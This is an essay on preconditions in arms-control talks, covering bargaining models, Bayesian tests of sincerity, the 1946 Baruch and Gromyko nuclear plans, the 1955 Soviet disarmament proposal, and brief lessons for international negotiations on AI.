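# Preconditions in Arms-Control Negotiations: Genuine Offers, Pretexts, and Talks on AI

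## What preconditions are and how to judge them

In arms control, a precondition is something one party must do or accept before another party will open talks or hold back its own weapons programme. Governments have attached preconditions to nuclear diplomacy since 1946, and similar ones now appear in the debate over limits on artificial intelligence (AI). A government may set a precondition because it wants an agreement and needs protection while negotiating it. It may also set one as a pretext, when it has already decided to act alone and expects to use its rival's refusal to justify that decision and shift the blame.

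A precondition often differs from an ordinary bargain only in the order of the steps. In 1859 the kingdom of Piedmont-Sardinia, which hoped to form an Italian state with French help, held manoeuvres near the Austrian border, and Austria mobilised. The other powers suggested a compromise in which Austria would pull its troops back and Piedmont would demobilise. Austria replied privately that Piedmont must demobilise first. Both versions required Piedmont to demobilise, but Austria's required it while Austrian troops were still at the border. The political scientist Trager, in *The Scope of Demands*, uses the episode to ask why anyone should have believed words that Austria could say without losing anything.

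An opening position, unlike a precondition, is what a party asks for once talks are under way. The party may soon trade it away, and nobody has to satisfy it before talks can begin. A ground rule concerns the talks themselves, such as the venue, the agenda or the secrecy of the minutes, and applies to both sides. The distinction is less clear when the rule concerns who may attend, since a government that refuses to meet a particular group is making a substantive demand. Conditional restraint is a promise to limit one's own programme only if, or only after, a rival does the same. It offers the rival a real concession in return, whereas a precondition for talks may offer nothing except a conversation.

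An ultimatum adds a deadline and a threat to a demand. In February 1991 the United States threatened a ground offensive unless Iraqi forces left Kuwait City within two days and all of Kuwait within seven. Iraq had already offered to leave the city in four days and the country in 21, and it could not have taken its equipment along on the shorter timetable. A state that sets a precondition says only that it will not negotiate until its rival complies, though this differs less from an ultimatum when everyone can see that the alternative to talks is an attack. *Talking to the Enemy*, Mastro and Siegel's study of wartime diplomacy, treats a state with preconditions as effectively closed to talks until the enemy meets them.

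### Motives for setting a precondition

The most defensible motive for setting a precondition is fear that the other side will cheat. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that because war is costly for both sides, two rational governments ought to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. He gives two main reasons why they may fail. First, each government knows things about its own strength and willingness to fight that the other does not, and has an incentive to misrepresent them. Second, even if both would prefer a settlement to war, one may later have an incentive to break it, so the other cannot rely on it. Fearon calls this second reason a commitment problem and argues that it causes preventive war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds a common mechanism behind several versions of the problem, including preventive war and preemptive attack.

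*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) applies the puzzle to weapons. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, roughly 2.2% of its output, and rivals who match each other's arms could in principle reach the same balance by agreement for much less. One obstacle is that a state that stops building weapons benefits only if its rival also stops and doesn't resume once the first state's factories have run down, and no court can enforce this. A natural response is to ask the rival to move first, but then the rival faces the commitment problem, because it must disarm on the strength of a promise. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the argument to AI. It argues that both of Fearon's obstacles, especially commitment problems, add to the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops artificial superintelligence.

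Domestic politics is another motive for setting preconditions. Malhotra, in *Negotiating Without Conditions*, observes that they suit politicians who otherwise disagree. Opponents of diplomacy get an easy excuse to abandon it if the enemy fails to comply, while supporters who fear the voters can point to compliance as an early success. The public tends to see the demand as fair because the enemy has behaved badly.

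Leaders also worry about looking weak. Min, in *A Theory of Wartime Negotiations*, finds no negotiations on about 83% of the days of interstate wars and attributes much of the silence to this fear. When Fidel Castro sent Lyndon Johnson a private message in 1964 proposing talks, he added that Johnson should not read it as a sign of weakness. In a model by Mastro and Siegel, even a slight downside to opening talks is enough for this fear to prevent them. Two states are at war, and state A can make an offer only if state B opens talks. Only B knows how much the war is hurting it. If B opens talks, A infers that the war is hurting B by more than some threshold amount, and offers just enough to satisfy a B exactly at that threshold. That B gets no more than it would have got by fighting on, so if opening talks has any downside, it won't open them. The same reasoning then applies to a B that the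 war is hurting slightly more, and so on, until the only B that opens talks is one so desperate that it would accept anything.

The model concerns wars already in progress, but Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, sees the same worry in peacetime. Advocates of arms control in Washington, Beijing and Moscow must fear that if they seem eager, the other side will demand concessions. A Russian official who wants to revive nuclear limits also has to overcome opposition from colleagues who would rather save them as a bargaining chip for talks on Ukraine. A government that demands something first can favour negotiation without appearing to need it, which is one reason even a sincere party sets preconditions.

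Preconditions can also cause delay, since neither government has to stop building while the two argue over whether one of them has met a condition. Talks can serve the same purpose. *International Negotiations*, by the former American officials Ford and Feith, gives an example from Thucydides, in which the Athenians pretended to consider a Spartan proposal to pull down fortifications and kept the discussion going until they had rebuilt their own walls higher than before.

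The last motive is cover. Coe and Vaynman report in their appendix that the United States sometimes proposed inspections during the Cold War that it would not have considered safe on its own soil, because it was confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and leave it the moral high ground. Spanier and Nogee, writing about the disarmament talks of the early Cold War, called such a built-in deal-breaker the "joker". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members to negotiate in good faith, but that duty is little help in spotting a joker, since it is the proposer's good faith that is in doubt.

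### What a demand reveals

A government with a pretext will say that it wants a deal, and so will a sincere one. This is Fearon's problem of private information again, and it means that an observer learns from an act only so far as the two kinds of government would differ in their readiness to take it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the lesson:

P(sincere | act) = P(sincere) × P(act | sincere) ÷ [P(sincere) × P(act | sincere) + P(pretext) × P(act | pretext)]

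P(act | sincere) is the probability that a sincere government would perform the act, and P(act | pretext) is the probability that a government looking for a pretext would.

Suppose an observer initially puts the chance that a government is sincere at 50%. (All the percentages in this example are invented.) The government then demands inspections before it will talk. If sincere and insincere governments each make that demand 80% of the time, the chance of sincerity remains 50% (0.40 ÷ 0.80). Repeating the demand more loudly or making it sound reasonable does not change this.

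Next the government offers to accept the same inspections at home. A sincere government might do this 60% of the time and an insincere one 10%, because a state that plans to keep building would be letting inspectors into the programme it means to expand. The chance of sincerity rises to 0.30 ÷ 0.35, or about 86%. The rival accepts, and the government responds with a new demand. A sincere government might do this 20% of the time, perhaps because it has learned something or its legislature has objected. An insincere government, which needed the rival to refuse, might do it 70% of the time. The chance of sincerity falls to about 63%.

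The arithmetic is easier to follow in odds. Even odds of 1 to 1, multiplied by 60/10, become 6 to 1, and multiplying by 20/70 lowers them to 12 to 7, or about 63%. An observer who began more suspicious, at 20%, would have risen to 60% after the offer and fallen to 30% after the new demand. Two observers can therefore agree about every act and still reach very different conclusions. The multiplication also assumes that the acts are independent once the observer knows which kind of government it faces, which is doubtful when a clever government has planned the whole series in advance.

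A costly signal is an act that a party wanting a deal would take more readily than one that does not, because the act is burdensome. Offering to accept inspection at home seems to qualify, but only if the other side might agree. A government that is certain of refusal can offer anything, so the 10% in the example might be nearer 40%, and the offer would raise the observer's estimate only from 50% to 60%. American officials argued over this issue in 1984, when the Office of the Secretary of Defense backed a proposal for unimpeded access to all military or government-owned facilities under a chemical weapons treaty. Coe and Vaynman record that the Joint Chiefs, the State Department and the intelligence agencies objected, arguing that the United States should not make proposals it could not itself accept. A foreign government that saw only the public text could not have known that most of the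 agencies in Washington feared the proposal would be accepted.

How much a party risks by sending a signal depends on the fallback outcome, meaning what each party gets if there is no agreement. Min calls this the "reversion outcome", treats it as the source of bargaining leverage, and adds that negotiating can change it. Some belligerents negotiate insincerely to improve their position for when the talks fail. The fallback outcome also matters when judging preconditions. A state that is well ahead in an arms race, and content to stay there, loses little if its rival refuses its conditions, so its demands deserve less credit than the same demands from a state with much to fear from continued competition.

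### Large demands and resolve

Trager shows that words alone can still carry information when a side can choose how much to demand. In his model, a Signaler sends a message, a Target chooses a small, medium or full concession, and the Signaler either accepts it or fights. Each side is one of three types, defined by the least it would settle for, and neither knows the other's type. Under some conditions, only the most resolved Signaler demands the full concession. The other two types ask for the medium one, even though they would prefer more and could claim to need it.

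The risk of getting nothing holds them back. If the Signaler insists on everything, only the least resolved Target will give way. The others conclude that no compromise they could accept will avert a fight, so they offer the minimum. Suppose a Signaler of middling resolve values the full concession at 90, the compromise at 60 and war at 35 (again, invented figures). It thinks there is a 10% chance that the Target would concede everything, a 50% chance that it would only compromise and a 40% chance that it would do neither. Asking for the compromise is worth 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 35, or 50. Demanding everything is worth 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 35, or 40.5, so the Signaler asks for the compromise, and the full demand remains a credible sign of the most resolved type. If the chance that the Target would concede everything rises to 40%, with 30% for each of the other types, the compromise is worth 52.5 and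 the full demand 57. This Signaler will then bluff by demanding everything, which makes the full demand much weaker evidence of high resolve.

Fearon had concluded the opposite, that the Target learns nothing from the scope of a costless demand. Trager attributes the difference to how Fearon's model divides the gains. In that model, the Target makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer over something infinitely divisible and keeps all the gains from avoiding war, so a Signaler gains nothing by revealing its type. Trager thinks such cases are rare in practice, because real compromises tend to come in a few discrete forms and need action from both sides.

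He also looked for this reasoning in internal British government documents from 1855 to 1914. Almost 5% of the inferences officials drew from private diplomacy rested on the observation that a high demand put agreement at risk. In 1906, for instance, Germany insisted that France give up control of the Moroccan police, and the British took Germany's lack of interest in an intermediate solution as a sign of determination. In 1859 the British ambassador to Austria drew a similar conclusion from the demand that Piedmont demobilise first, and reported "not the smallest hope" of a compromise. This is a modest share, and the documents show only what officials believed, which may have been wrong.

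The argument has a more basic limit for judging preconditions, because every type of Signaler in the model prefers the full concession to war. A government using a demand as a pretext does not have that preference and would be embarrassed to receive what it asked for. A large demand can therefore distinguish resolved governments from irresolute ones, but it doesn't show whether a resolved government wants the concession or the refusal. The American timetable of February 1991 for Iraq's withdrawal is consistent with either motive. One American aim by then was to weaken an army that threatened its neighbours, and a faster withdrawal served that aim. But as Trager notes, insisting on it also ensured that Iraq would make no partial concession.

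### Testing the demand itself

An observer can learn something from the content of a condition as well as from the conduct of the side that sets it. Malhotra proposes two criteria. The other side must be able to meet the condition, and meeting it must not much weaken that side's bargaining power in the talks that follow.

His examples come from violent conflicts. When the Sri Lankan government demanded a temporary halt to violence before talks, the Tamil Tigers could comply because they controlled all the anti-government violence, and they could take up arms again if the talks failed. The Israeli prime minister Ariel Sharon made a similar demand of the Palestinian Authority, which could not comply because it did not control Hamas. The demand therefore gave Hamas a veto over negotiations. A later Israeli suggestion, that the Authority recognise Israel as a Jewish state before final-status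 talks, did not meet the leverage criterion because recognition would have been hard to retract if the talks failed.

The criteria also apply easily to weapons. A government that controls its own test sites can suspend testing and resume it later, so a demand for a pause meets both criteria. A demand that it first destroy its stockpile fails on leverage, because destruction is what the talks are supposed to be about. Inspection is harder to judge, because a government can expel inspectors at any time but cannot take back what they have learned.

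Malhotra regards a condition that fails either criterion as a sign of flawed strategy, political gamesmanship, or perhaps both, so failure alone does not prove that the condition is a pretext. It can also be hard to tell whether a government is able to meet a condition. He suggests that North Korea's leaders might have been unable to promise to honour earlier agreements as a condition of new talks, because doing so would have signalled weakness at home during a succession. Governments that dislike a condition can always claim to be constrained in this way, and outsiders will struggle to check the claim.

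Ford and Feith argue the other side. They wrote for the incoming administration of Barack Obama, who had said during his campaign that he would negotiate with hostile governments without preconditions. Feith had run policy at the Pentagon from 2001 to 2005, and Ford had been a senior State Department official for verification. They reject as principles both Obama's position and the view that a president should never sit down with such regimes. They see negotiation as a tool with drawbacks that its enthusiasts overlook.

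Negotiating with the United States raises a dictator's standing at home and abroad, and American officials should not grant this "for light reasons—or for free". Compliance is also uneven, because a free press and a legislature hold a democracy to its commitments, while a closed state can cheat secretly and dispute the evidence. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, yet the United States stayed in the treaty until 2002, more than fifteen years after it had detected the breach. After Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, an international conference in Paris could not agree on a resolution that even named Iraq. Ford and Feith also warn that talks can create a false sense of security and distract governments from taking their own precautions.

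Ford and Feith never argue for preconditions by name, but a case for them follows from their arguments. If the meeting itself is worth something to the other side, the state that grants it should get something in return. If the other side can expand its programme under cover of talks, that state should ask for a pause before they begin. The point about uneven compliance supports preconditions less well than it may seem to. Krasnoyarsk was a failure to enforce a treaty already in force, and nothing the Soviet Union might have done before the negotiations would have prevented it. On stalling, Malhotra is closer to Ford and Feith than their conclusions suggest. He too thinks that time favours North Korea as its nuclear capability grows, and concludes that any talks must happen very soon. Whether a demand for a freeze saves time or wastes it depends on how quickly the other side can meet it,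 so the criterion of capability applies here too.

### Why a sincere state may refuse inspection

Arms-control conditions very often concern inspection, and a refusal looks damning: a state with nothing to hide should open its doors. Coe and Vaynman explain why this inference is unsafe. In their model, state B may arm in secret and state A may respond with war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Both would be better off with a deal in which B stays unarmed and A rewards it. A deal holds only if B has more to lose from detection than to gain from cheating, which they express as

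δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is B's temptation to arm. An attempt costs k, succeeds within one period with probability λ, and on success leaves B better off by G than the punishment for cheating would. On the left-hand side, S is the value the deal saves both sides, and so the most A can offer B to reward compliance. B forfeits that reward if its attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become obvious, or if the attempt fails and A detects it, which happens with probability τ. The discount factor δ appears because the consequences arrive one period later.

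If we ignore discounting and use the illustrative values k = 1, G = 30 and S = 5, a 10% chance of success per period makes the temptation 0.1 × 30 − 1, or 2, and the deal survives if A detects at least one attempt in three. Raising the chance of success to 15% increases the temptation to 3.5, and A must then detect about 65% of attempts. A state that could build the weapon faster therefore needs closer monitoring. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum detection rate the transparency requirement. The parties can make a deal without inspectors if spies and satellites can meet the requirement; otherwise, B has to let A inspect.

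A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also reveals how to attack the base. The more A learns from inspecting B, the better it would do in a war, and beyond some point it would gain more by exploiting its knowledge than by keeping the deal. The security requirement is that access stay below this point. The tension between this and the transparency requirement is the transparency-security trade-off. If A needs more access to be satisfied than B can safely give, no inspection scheme will work. B will then refuse a deal even if it prefers one to an arms race and would honour it, because A, the inspecting side, now has the commitment problem and cannot credibly promise not to use what it finds.

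In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, and monitoring would never have to be perfect. A government that insists on certainty is therefore asking for more than an agreement requires.

The trade-off is more severe for some weapons and states than for others. Cyber weapons lack the size and distinctive appearance that set warships apart from civilian vessels. A ban on producing fissile material, the explosive ingredient of nuclear weapons, involves a few big plants, while a ban on turning that material into bombs might involve inspections at many military bases. Access is also a bigger sacrifice for a secretive state than for an open one, particularly where the army or the security service runs the sites.

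The best evidence comes from the years between the world wars, because Britain, the reluctant party, was hiding weakness. The great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties without inspection, since a battleship took years to build and foreign agents could watch the shipyards. They reached no agreement on armies or air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers and conscripts could swell an army at short notice, so verification needed inspectors, and France insisted on them. Such inspection was feasible, since the Allies had imposed it on Germany after the First World War and both Britain and France thought it had worked. But Britain refused to be inspected itself. In 1932 the Admiralty warned the cabinet that some stocks of war material had sunk to a "dangerously low level", tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. Ministers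 feared that if France saw how little there was, it would stop believing in Britain's guarantee against a German attack.

Both superpowers understood the problem early in the Cold War. The CIA observed in a 1951 estimate that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to conceal things but would increase the risk of disclosing sensitive American information. A proposed freeze on missiles and bombers failed in 1964, in part because it required inspections that neither side really wanted on its own territory. The two sides reached the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count launchers from orbit. Satellites could not count the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines instead. In Coe and Vaynman's reading, the two sides redesigned the inspections for the 1987 intermediate-range missile treaty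 until they exposed less.

Their remaining case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Following work by Gregory Koblentz, they argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections because he feared for his own safety, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and the disputed sites included his palaces. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

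Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The figure shows that the trade-off arose in important places, but it is little evidence of how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman chose the settings themselves, and officials who resist inspection usually have several reasons. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro dispute the Iraqi case, arguing that inspectors could never have proved the absence of weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that permanent and sufficiently intrusive inspection would have proved it.

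A cheating state can cite security as easily as an honest one, so refusing intrusive inspection is only weak evidence of cheating. Suppose a state with something to hide would refuse 90% of the time, and an honest state with real secrets 70% of the time. An observer who initially saw a 50% chance that the state was honest should lower that to about 44% after a refusal. What the state does next is better evidence. An honest state has reason to look for a method that detects violations and reveals little else, such as a sensor with a narrow purpose or a neutral body that reports only on compliance, while a cheating state has no use for any method that works. But the honest state must still trust the neutral body, and Iraq had grounds for doubt because the CIA had reportedly placed its own people on the United Nations inspection teams.

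## American nuclear control plans, 1946 to 1955

The United States was the first country to build an atomic bomb, so it was also the first to decide what it would want in exchange for giving the bomb up. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, gave several answers in 1945. In July he wanted to make the liberalisation of Soviet domestic rule a precondition for cooperation on atomic energy. By September he had accepted that Moscow was unlikely to agree, and he proposed a simple covenant under which the Soviet Union would not develop the bomb, while the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use its own bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace these changes in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the lessons of the early nuclear years for later technologies. They point out that Stimson had given no thought to safeguards or punishments.

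Vannevar Bush, who had directed wartime research, proposed in November that countries proceed in steps. They would first exchange basic science, then admit United Nations inspectors while gradually sharing information about materials and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, took a version of this plan to Moscow in December. His department had loosened it so that one stage could begin before the previous one had finished, and Byrnes left out key passages on stages and had to restore them after President Truman objected. Stalin agreed that a United Nations commission should study the problem, and the General Assembly created the Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946.

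### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to Baruch

Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, to study international control. A group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did most of the work and finished it in March 1946. They assumed that inspection alone would not be enough, so they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and carry out all the dangerous work. Countries could still run power stations, under licence and inspection, on fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it unsuitable for bombs. Denaturing was a speculative idea even then, and it has not worked as the consultants hoped.

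In case the scheme collapsed, the consultants also planned for the Authority to spread its reactors and factories among several countries, so that no single country would be left with all of them. This partly addressed the commitment problem, because a government has less need to trust its rivals' promises if a breach would leave everyone in a similar position. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on transparency and cooperation for enforcement rather than on immediate punishment. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end of a phased process, but the consultants did not specify when it would stop making new ones or whether the existing ones would be destroyed.

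Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress and to conservatives, to present an American plan at the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and rewrote it. On 14 June, he presented *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) to the Commission. He told its members that they faced a choice "between the quick and the dead", and then set out his terms.

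The first step was a survey of raw materials, which would have exposed Soviet secrets while the United States revealed nothing comparable. The Authority would then own or manage all atomic work "potentially dangerous to world security" and license or inspect the rest. Nogee (1960) writes in *The diplomacy of disarmament* that it would own every uranium and thorium mine, but Zaidi and Dafoe say that Baruch shifted mining and refining to private industry. A country that broke the rules would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

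The United States would make its main concession last. Australia's foreign minister, Evatt, relayed the wording to his government in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*. Once the control system was working effectively and the punishments were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its technical knowledge. The delegates received the speech warmly, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many privately thought the veto clause "unrealistic".

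### Gromyko's reverse order

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later with the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946), which proposed an immediate ban, the step that came last in Baruch's plan. According to a New Zealand newspaper report, *RUSSIAN VIEWS ON ATOMIC ENERGY*, governments would destroy their bombs within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Each country would punish its own offenders. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would see that countries kept the agreement, but both would answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union would keep its veto. The Otago Daily Times' *SOVIET'S PROPOSAL* (1946) carried the objection that the ban would start without inspection or sanctions, and that the Council seemed unlikely to approve any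 later.

The sequence Gromyko proposed required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. American officials regarded the bomb as a counterweight to the much larger Soviet army. The United States could have built more bombs, since its scientists would still have known how, but it could not have recovered the lost time if the Soviet promise had turned out to be false.

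The Baruch Plan's sequence of steps required the Soviet Union to show foreigners its uranium and atomic facilities while the United States went on making bombs. If the arrangement then collapsed, the United States would still know which Soviet sites to target. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because Washington could have abandoned the process after the early stages, having given up very little.

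Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, saw the problem at the time. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, and that Washington was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue negotiating. Both plans fail Malhotra's leverage criterion because each required the rival to surrender its best bargaining asset at the start.

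The United States also had a secret to protect, which was how few atomic bombs it had. One American war plan from January 1946 assumed there were 196, when the true number was about seven. Truman did not know the figure either, and was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947. Like Britain in 1932, the United States risked exposing its weakness if it admitted inspectors.

Gromyko objected to the form of the American offer as well as its content. *ATOMIC ENERGY CONTROL*, a newspaper report from that summer, reports that he called inspection overrated and said no country had the right to tell the others to accept its plan or have no convention. On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved the essentials of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko's own position had changed little. A dispatch in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* describes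 him as still demanding an early, separate ban, while the majority wanted the ban included in a single treaty on control. No plan could work without Soviet consent, so the Soviet abstention in effect blocked the American plan.

### Did Baruch want a refusal?

Nogee, who later developed the "joker" thesis with Spanier, argues that every disarmament plan from either side after 1945 hid at least one deal-breaker, or "joker", among popular proposals. When the rival rejected the package, the proposer could accuse it of opposing disarmament altogether. He identifies the joker in Gromyko's plan as the ban without workable controls, and the one in Baruch's as the abolition of the veto.

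The veto clause fits the description well. Baruch had added it to the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme although the control system did not need it and the Soviet attitude to the veto was well known. If a country broke the treaty, the others could already act together in self-defence under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought the clause would make little practical difference, but the United States never offered to drop it.

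This stubbornness has less cynical explanations. Baruch wanted public recognition, and he may also have wanted to limit the damage to the United States if the Soviet Union reneged. He had told the American public how important the clause was, which left him little room to retreat. Nogee himself allows that the Americans may have meant to trade the clause for Soviet acceptance of the rest of the plan, but the Soviet Union never accepted the rest, so this possibility was never tested.

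It also matters whether Washington would have welcomed Soviet acceptance. Nogee thinks the plan would have served American interests well, because it would have barred the Soviet Union from the research needed to build a bomb while Americans kept what they already knew. His one doubt is whether Congress would have accepted it. The Americans also could not have been certain that the Soviets would refuse. Nogee notes that nobody in the mid-1940s could assume that the Soviet leaders would find international ownership wholly unacceptable. These points count against treating the plan as a pure pretext.

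Yet officials then believed that a refusal would do Washington little harm. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually told people that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. (It tested one in August 1949.) According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch and his associates thought they had offered as much as the United States safely could, and preferred no agreement to a more generous one. They also thought it important that Moscow take the blame for any failure. By mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was continuing the talks for propaganda.

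Later accounts disagree about whether the Baruch Plan was a sincere offer. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls it an early and serious attempt at control, while the historian Shane Maddock sees it as a deliberate propaganda ploy. The evidence fits a view between these two. Baruch would probably have accepted Soviet agreement to his own terms, but he had no strong reason to look for terms that Moscow could accept.

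A better offer might not have helped. After August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to building a Soviet bomb, and he opposed admitting foreign inspectors. According to the introduction to the University of Maryland's collection of Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. Historians think Moscow proposed Gromyko's plan for propaganda, and perhaps to learn about the American programme, without expecting Washington to accept it.

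Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. The second remark slightly weakens the first, because it leaves open what Stalin would have done if he had believed the Americans would give up their bombs. Still, nothing in the record suggests that Stalin was looking for a scheme he could accept, though historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

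### Lessons for other technologies

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" and doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have prevented it. The trade-off between transparency and security was severe, and they find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. Any staged plan also favours each side at different points, and the two governments may disagree about how large each advantage is. Success would have needed very different circumstances, such as military parity, less conflict in Europe and Asia, or leaders who were far more worried about an arms race.

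They do find some encouragement in how far the proposals got. A frightening new technology can make radical schemes politically acceptable, and even "realists", who think mainly in terms of national power, may support them. Baruch was one such realist and Truman perhaps another, but both soon lost interest. Secrecy made matters worse, because Groves controlled much of the information about the atomic programme and used it to win arguments about how long the American monopoly would last.

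A rejected plan can also be reused as an ultimatum. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot wanted an ultimatum requiring Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or suffer atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities. Truman's government did not act on such ideas. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this partly to war-weariness, poor intelligence about targets and a shortage of bombs. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947.

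Zaidi and Dafoe wrote with AI in mind, but they stress that the analogy is limited. Private companies lead AI development, the barriers to entry are lower, and outsiders can detect a nuclear test or a missile deployment more easily than comparable progress in AI. Extra nuclear weapons also add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas the strategic value of AI has no obvious ceiling. If there is no ceiling, a state that leads in AI may see even less reason than Baruch did to soften its conditions. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that the episode is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome.

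### The Soviet proposal of May 1955

By the early 1950s the Baruch Plan was out of date because the United States and the Soviet Union both had stockpiles of atomic weapons, and there was no known way to find bombs a government had already hidden. The United States quietly left the plan out of its 1954 proposals. Serious talks moved to a private subcommittee of five countries (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada), which discussed packages of cuts in both conventional and nuclear forces.

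The dispute over whether prohibition or international control should come first had also eased. In January 1952 the Soviet Union proposed that both take effect at the same time, though it wanted limits on the control body's powers. It later accepted a British and French plan of June 1954 as a basis for negotiation.

On 10 May 1955 the Soviet delegation moved much closer to the Western position. For years it had asked the great powers to cut their forces by a third, which would have preserved its own advantage in numbers. Now it accepted ceilings close to those the West had proposed, of 1 to 1.5 million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. It also accepted the British and French timetable for nuclear weapons. A ban on their use would begin when countries had made 75% of the conventional cuts, and countries would eliminate the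 weapons when the cuts were complete, rather than within three months, as Gromyko had wanted.

The proposal included an early end to nuclear tests and a system of control posts at strategic centres to warn of a surprise attack. In it, Soviet negotiators also acknowledged publicly for the first time that no known system could detect a secret store of atomic or hydrogen bombs.

The United States responded in stages. At the Geneva summit in July, President Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange military blueprints and photograph each other's territory from the air. On 6 September the United States placed a reservation on all its pre-summit disarmament proposals, neither disavowing nor reaffirming them. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, said that advances in weapons might have made much of the earlier discussion of inspection outdated.

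The Soviet proposal made the lower force levels depend on a promise by all countries to close their military bases abroad. Nogee identifies this condition as the proposal's joker and takes it to mean the end of the NATO and SEATO alliances. The West could not accept it without first settling its political conflicts with Moscow. On this reading, the Soviet Union had replaced one impossible demand, the one-third cut, with another.

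Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, argues that the American government was the main obstacle to a treaty. He thinks the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms by May 1955, and concludes from declassified American documents that the United States did not want a treaty. His sources include National Security Council records and memoranda from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the secretary of defense. The government released one of these memoranda in full only in July 1989, after he had asked for it.

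Evangelista describes the situation as Deadlock rather than the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game that theorists usually apply to arms races. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a government most prefers to arm while its rival disarms (4 points), followed by both disarming (3), both arming (2) and disarming alone (1). Cheating on a deal gains it one point in the first round, but if the rival responds by arming, it gets one point less in every later round than it would have by keeping the deal. Tit for tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the rival's last move, can therefore keep both sides disarmed.

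In Deadlock the two middle scores change places, so the government scores 3 if both sides arm and only 2 if both disarm. It therefore prefers the arms race to the treaty. A threat to resume the race does not worry it, and a concession from the rival gives it no reason to make one in return.

Evangelista uses the case to criticise theories that treat a state as a single actor and so ignore domestic pressure to arm. He also questions theories that blame failed cooperation on individual leaders' mistaken beliefs. If those who want to keep building weapons are strong enough, a friendlier rival will not change the result. His evidence about the Soviet side is less direct and draws partly on Khrushchev's taped reminiscences and a defector's memoir. According to his sources, Moscow also announced a second round of troop reductions in May 1956. This suggests that the Soviet leaders were serious about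 smaller forces, but it also makes their 1955 concession look smaller if they were going to cut their army anyway.

There was an honest case for the American reservation. Hidden stockpiles were a real problem, as Moscow had just admitted, and Eisenhower had appointed Stassen to rethink disarmament policy in March, before the Soviet offer. But on Nogee's account, the stockpiles had become impossible to verify by the early 1950s, and the Western powers kept offering comprehensive plans until the spring of 1955. Hidden stockpiles also explain much less about the retreat from limits on troops. The timing supports Evangelista's account, though it cannot show how much of the reluctance came from the Soviet offer and how much from the policy review already under way.

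The evidence for the joker thesis is mixed. The thesis correctly predicts that apparent progress on one issue would come with a new obstacle elsewhere. But almost any unwelcome demand can look like a joker after talks have failed, and Nogee concedes that some may have been bargaining points or the products of unresolved disputes inside a government. A firmer test is to accept the rest of the package and see whether the proposer drops the disputed clause. Soviet acceptance of American terms would later test the American position on missiles in a similar way in the 1980s. Washington did not try this with the demand about foreign bases in 1955. The thesis also does little to explain why a government would withdraw its own earlier terms when its rival moves towards them.

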